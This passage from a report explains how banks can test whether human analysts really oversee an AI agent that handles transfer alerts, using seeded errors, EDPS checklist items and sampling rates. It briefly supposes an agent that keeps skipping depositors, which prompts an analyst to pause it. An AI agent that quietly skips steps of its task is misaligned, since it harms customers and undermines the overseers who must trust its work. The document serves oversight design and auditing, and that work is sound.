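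Bank investigators may agree more or less often than clinicians. A bank can measure this by having two investigators judge each sampled case independently, without seeing the first analyst's decision. It should calculate the catch rate twice, counting the disputed cases once as errors and once as correct decisions, and update the result when better evidence arrives. Seeded errors avoid most of this disagreement because the tester knows what she changed.

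Finally, a test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. If an analyst accepts a seeded recommendation to release €48,000, the payment must not go through. The tester should use invented accounts or software that blocks the action, and a second person should keep a list of every test case so that all of them are removed from the system. The bank must also keep test cases out of its training data and its reports to the authorities. If testers find a real error, they should correct it immediately and use a copy to test the analysts.

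### Mistaken assumptions about oversight

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS lists assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of reviewers, and illustrates each with a case. A bank can turn many of them into tests:

| Mistaken assumption | Case in the EDPS paper | Test for the €48,000 transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The system will pass unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect some serious conditions, such as heart attacks | Submit copies with unusual details and count how many become alerts |
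| Reviewers are free to disagree | Some managers in Polish employment offices discouraged or banned overrides of a system that sorted job seekers | Check whether analysts who held large transfers had to justify themselves more than those who released them |
| Reviewers want to find mistakes | Targets in Australia's Robodebt scheme rewarded staff for the volume of debt notices, not their accuracy | Compare catch rates under strict and relaxed targets for closing alerts |
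| Explanations help reviewers | Clinicians chose worse treatments when wrong advice came with a simple explanation | Plant the same false claim with and without the agent's explanation |
| Reviewers can make up for a weak system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology | Measure the agent's error rate before any analyst corrects it |

Most of these cases come from health care and public services, and the EDPS chose them as illustrations. They show that each assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in banks.

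The paper also warns that checking a sample does not protect people outside it. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

### The EDPS checklist

In May 2026 the EDPS followed the paper with a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not establish whether an organisation complies with the law. DLA Piper considers it useful for companies too, including banks that assess creditworthiness with AI. Its main items could apply to the importer's transfer like this:

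| Item | What the bank would do |
|---|---|
| Performance measures for oversight | Report the share of seeded errors that analysts correct, next to the override rate |
| Tests without the system | Have the analyst investigate a copy of the file without the score or the agent's summary |
| Independent decisions by more than one person | Ask two analysts whether to close the importer's account, and record how often such pairs disagree |
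| "Stop-the-line" authority | Let an analyst pause the agent, without fear of punishment, if it keeps skipping the depositors |
| A maximum workload per shift | Stop assigning alerts to an analyst who has reached her limit |
| Reaction times | Measure how long it takes to put a hold on the transfer after the alert appears |
| Planted anomalies | Add false summaries to the queue, provided that this harms neither customers nor the analysts' work |
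| Samples of decision logs | Include transfers that the bank released as well as those it held |

The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate. For the agent that closes 6,000 alerts a day, a 10% sample would be 600 reviews a day, which would occupy 12 analysts. For a lending team that makes 50 decisions a month, it would be five reviews a month, too few to estimate an error rate. A bank should first work out how many cases it must review to estimate the error rate, then set the percentage to match.

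An organisation can tick many of the boxes by measuring something, whatever the result. A bank whose analysts catch 20% of seeded errors could tick the same boxes as one whose analysts catch 90%. The EDPS does set one broader condition, that an organisation should not deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly. If the tests show that analysts correctly overturn a large share of the agent's recommendations, the bank should fix or withdraw the agent before it hires more reviewers.

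### Few published results

Very little evidence from these tests is public. The clearest example from finance is U.S. Bank's below-threshold results, which became public through an enforcement case. There appear to be no published figures on how many seeded errors a bank's reviewers catch in their normal work, or how long staff take to stop a system in a drill. Experiments have measured fraud analysts' catch rates, but under research conditions.

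Outside finance, published findings mostly describe how often people agree with a system. The EDPS cites an external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Like a bank's override rate, that figure does not show whether the officers rejected the right recommendations. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that hiring managers using automated recruitment weighed up some candidates properly but rejected others with a click because of a low score. This is good evidence that reviewers can approve decisions without examining them, but the ICO does not give a catch rate.

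Supervisors have asked for better measurement of oversight but have not yet provided a common method. The Financial Stability Board's June draft recommends that firms assess whether their overseers are effective and investigate cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged, but it gives no test procedure or results. In 2025 the EDPS called for standard ways to measure how well human oversight performs.

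Banks have reason to keep their results private, because criminals could use detailed figures to find out which transfers are least likely to attract attention, and supervisors could treat a poor result as evidence of a violation. Confidential reporting would keep the figures from criminals. In its case against U.S. Bank, the U.S. Department of Justice asked the court to make the bank meet FinCEN once a year for two years and identify the independent tests of how it generated, investigated and resolved alerts. If supervisors collected results from many banks in the same format, they could publish the range of catch rates and response times without naming any bank.
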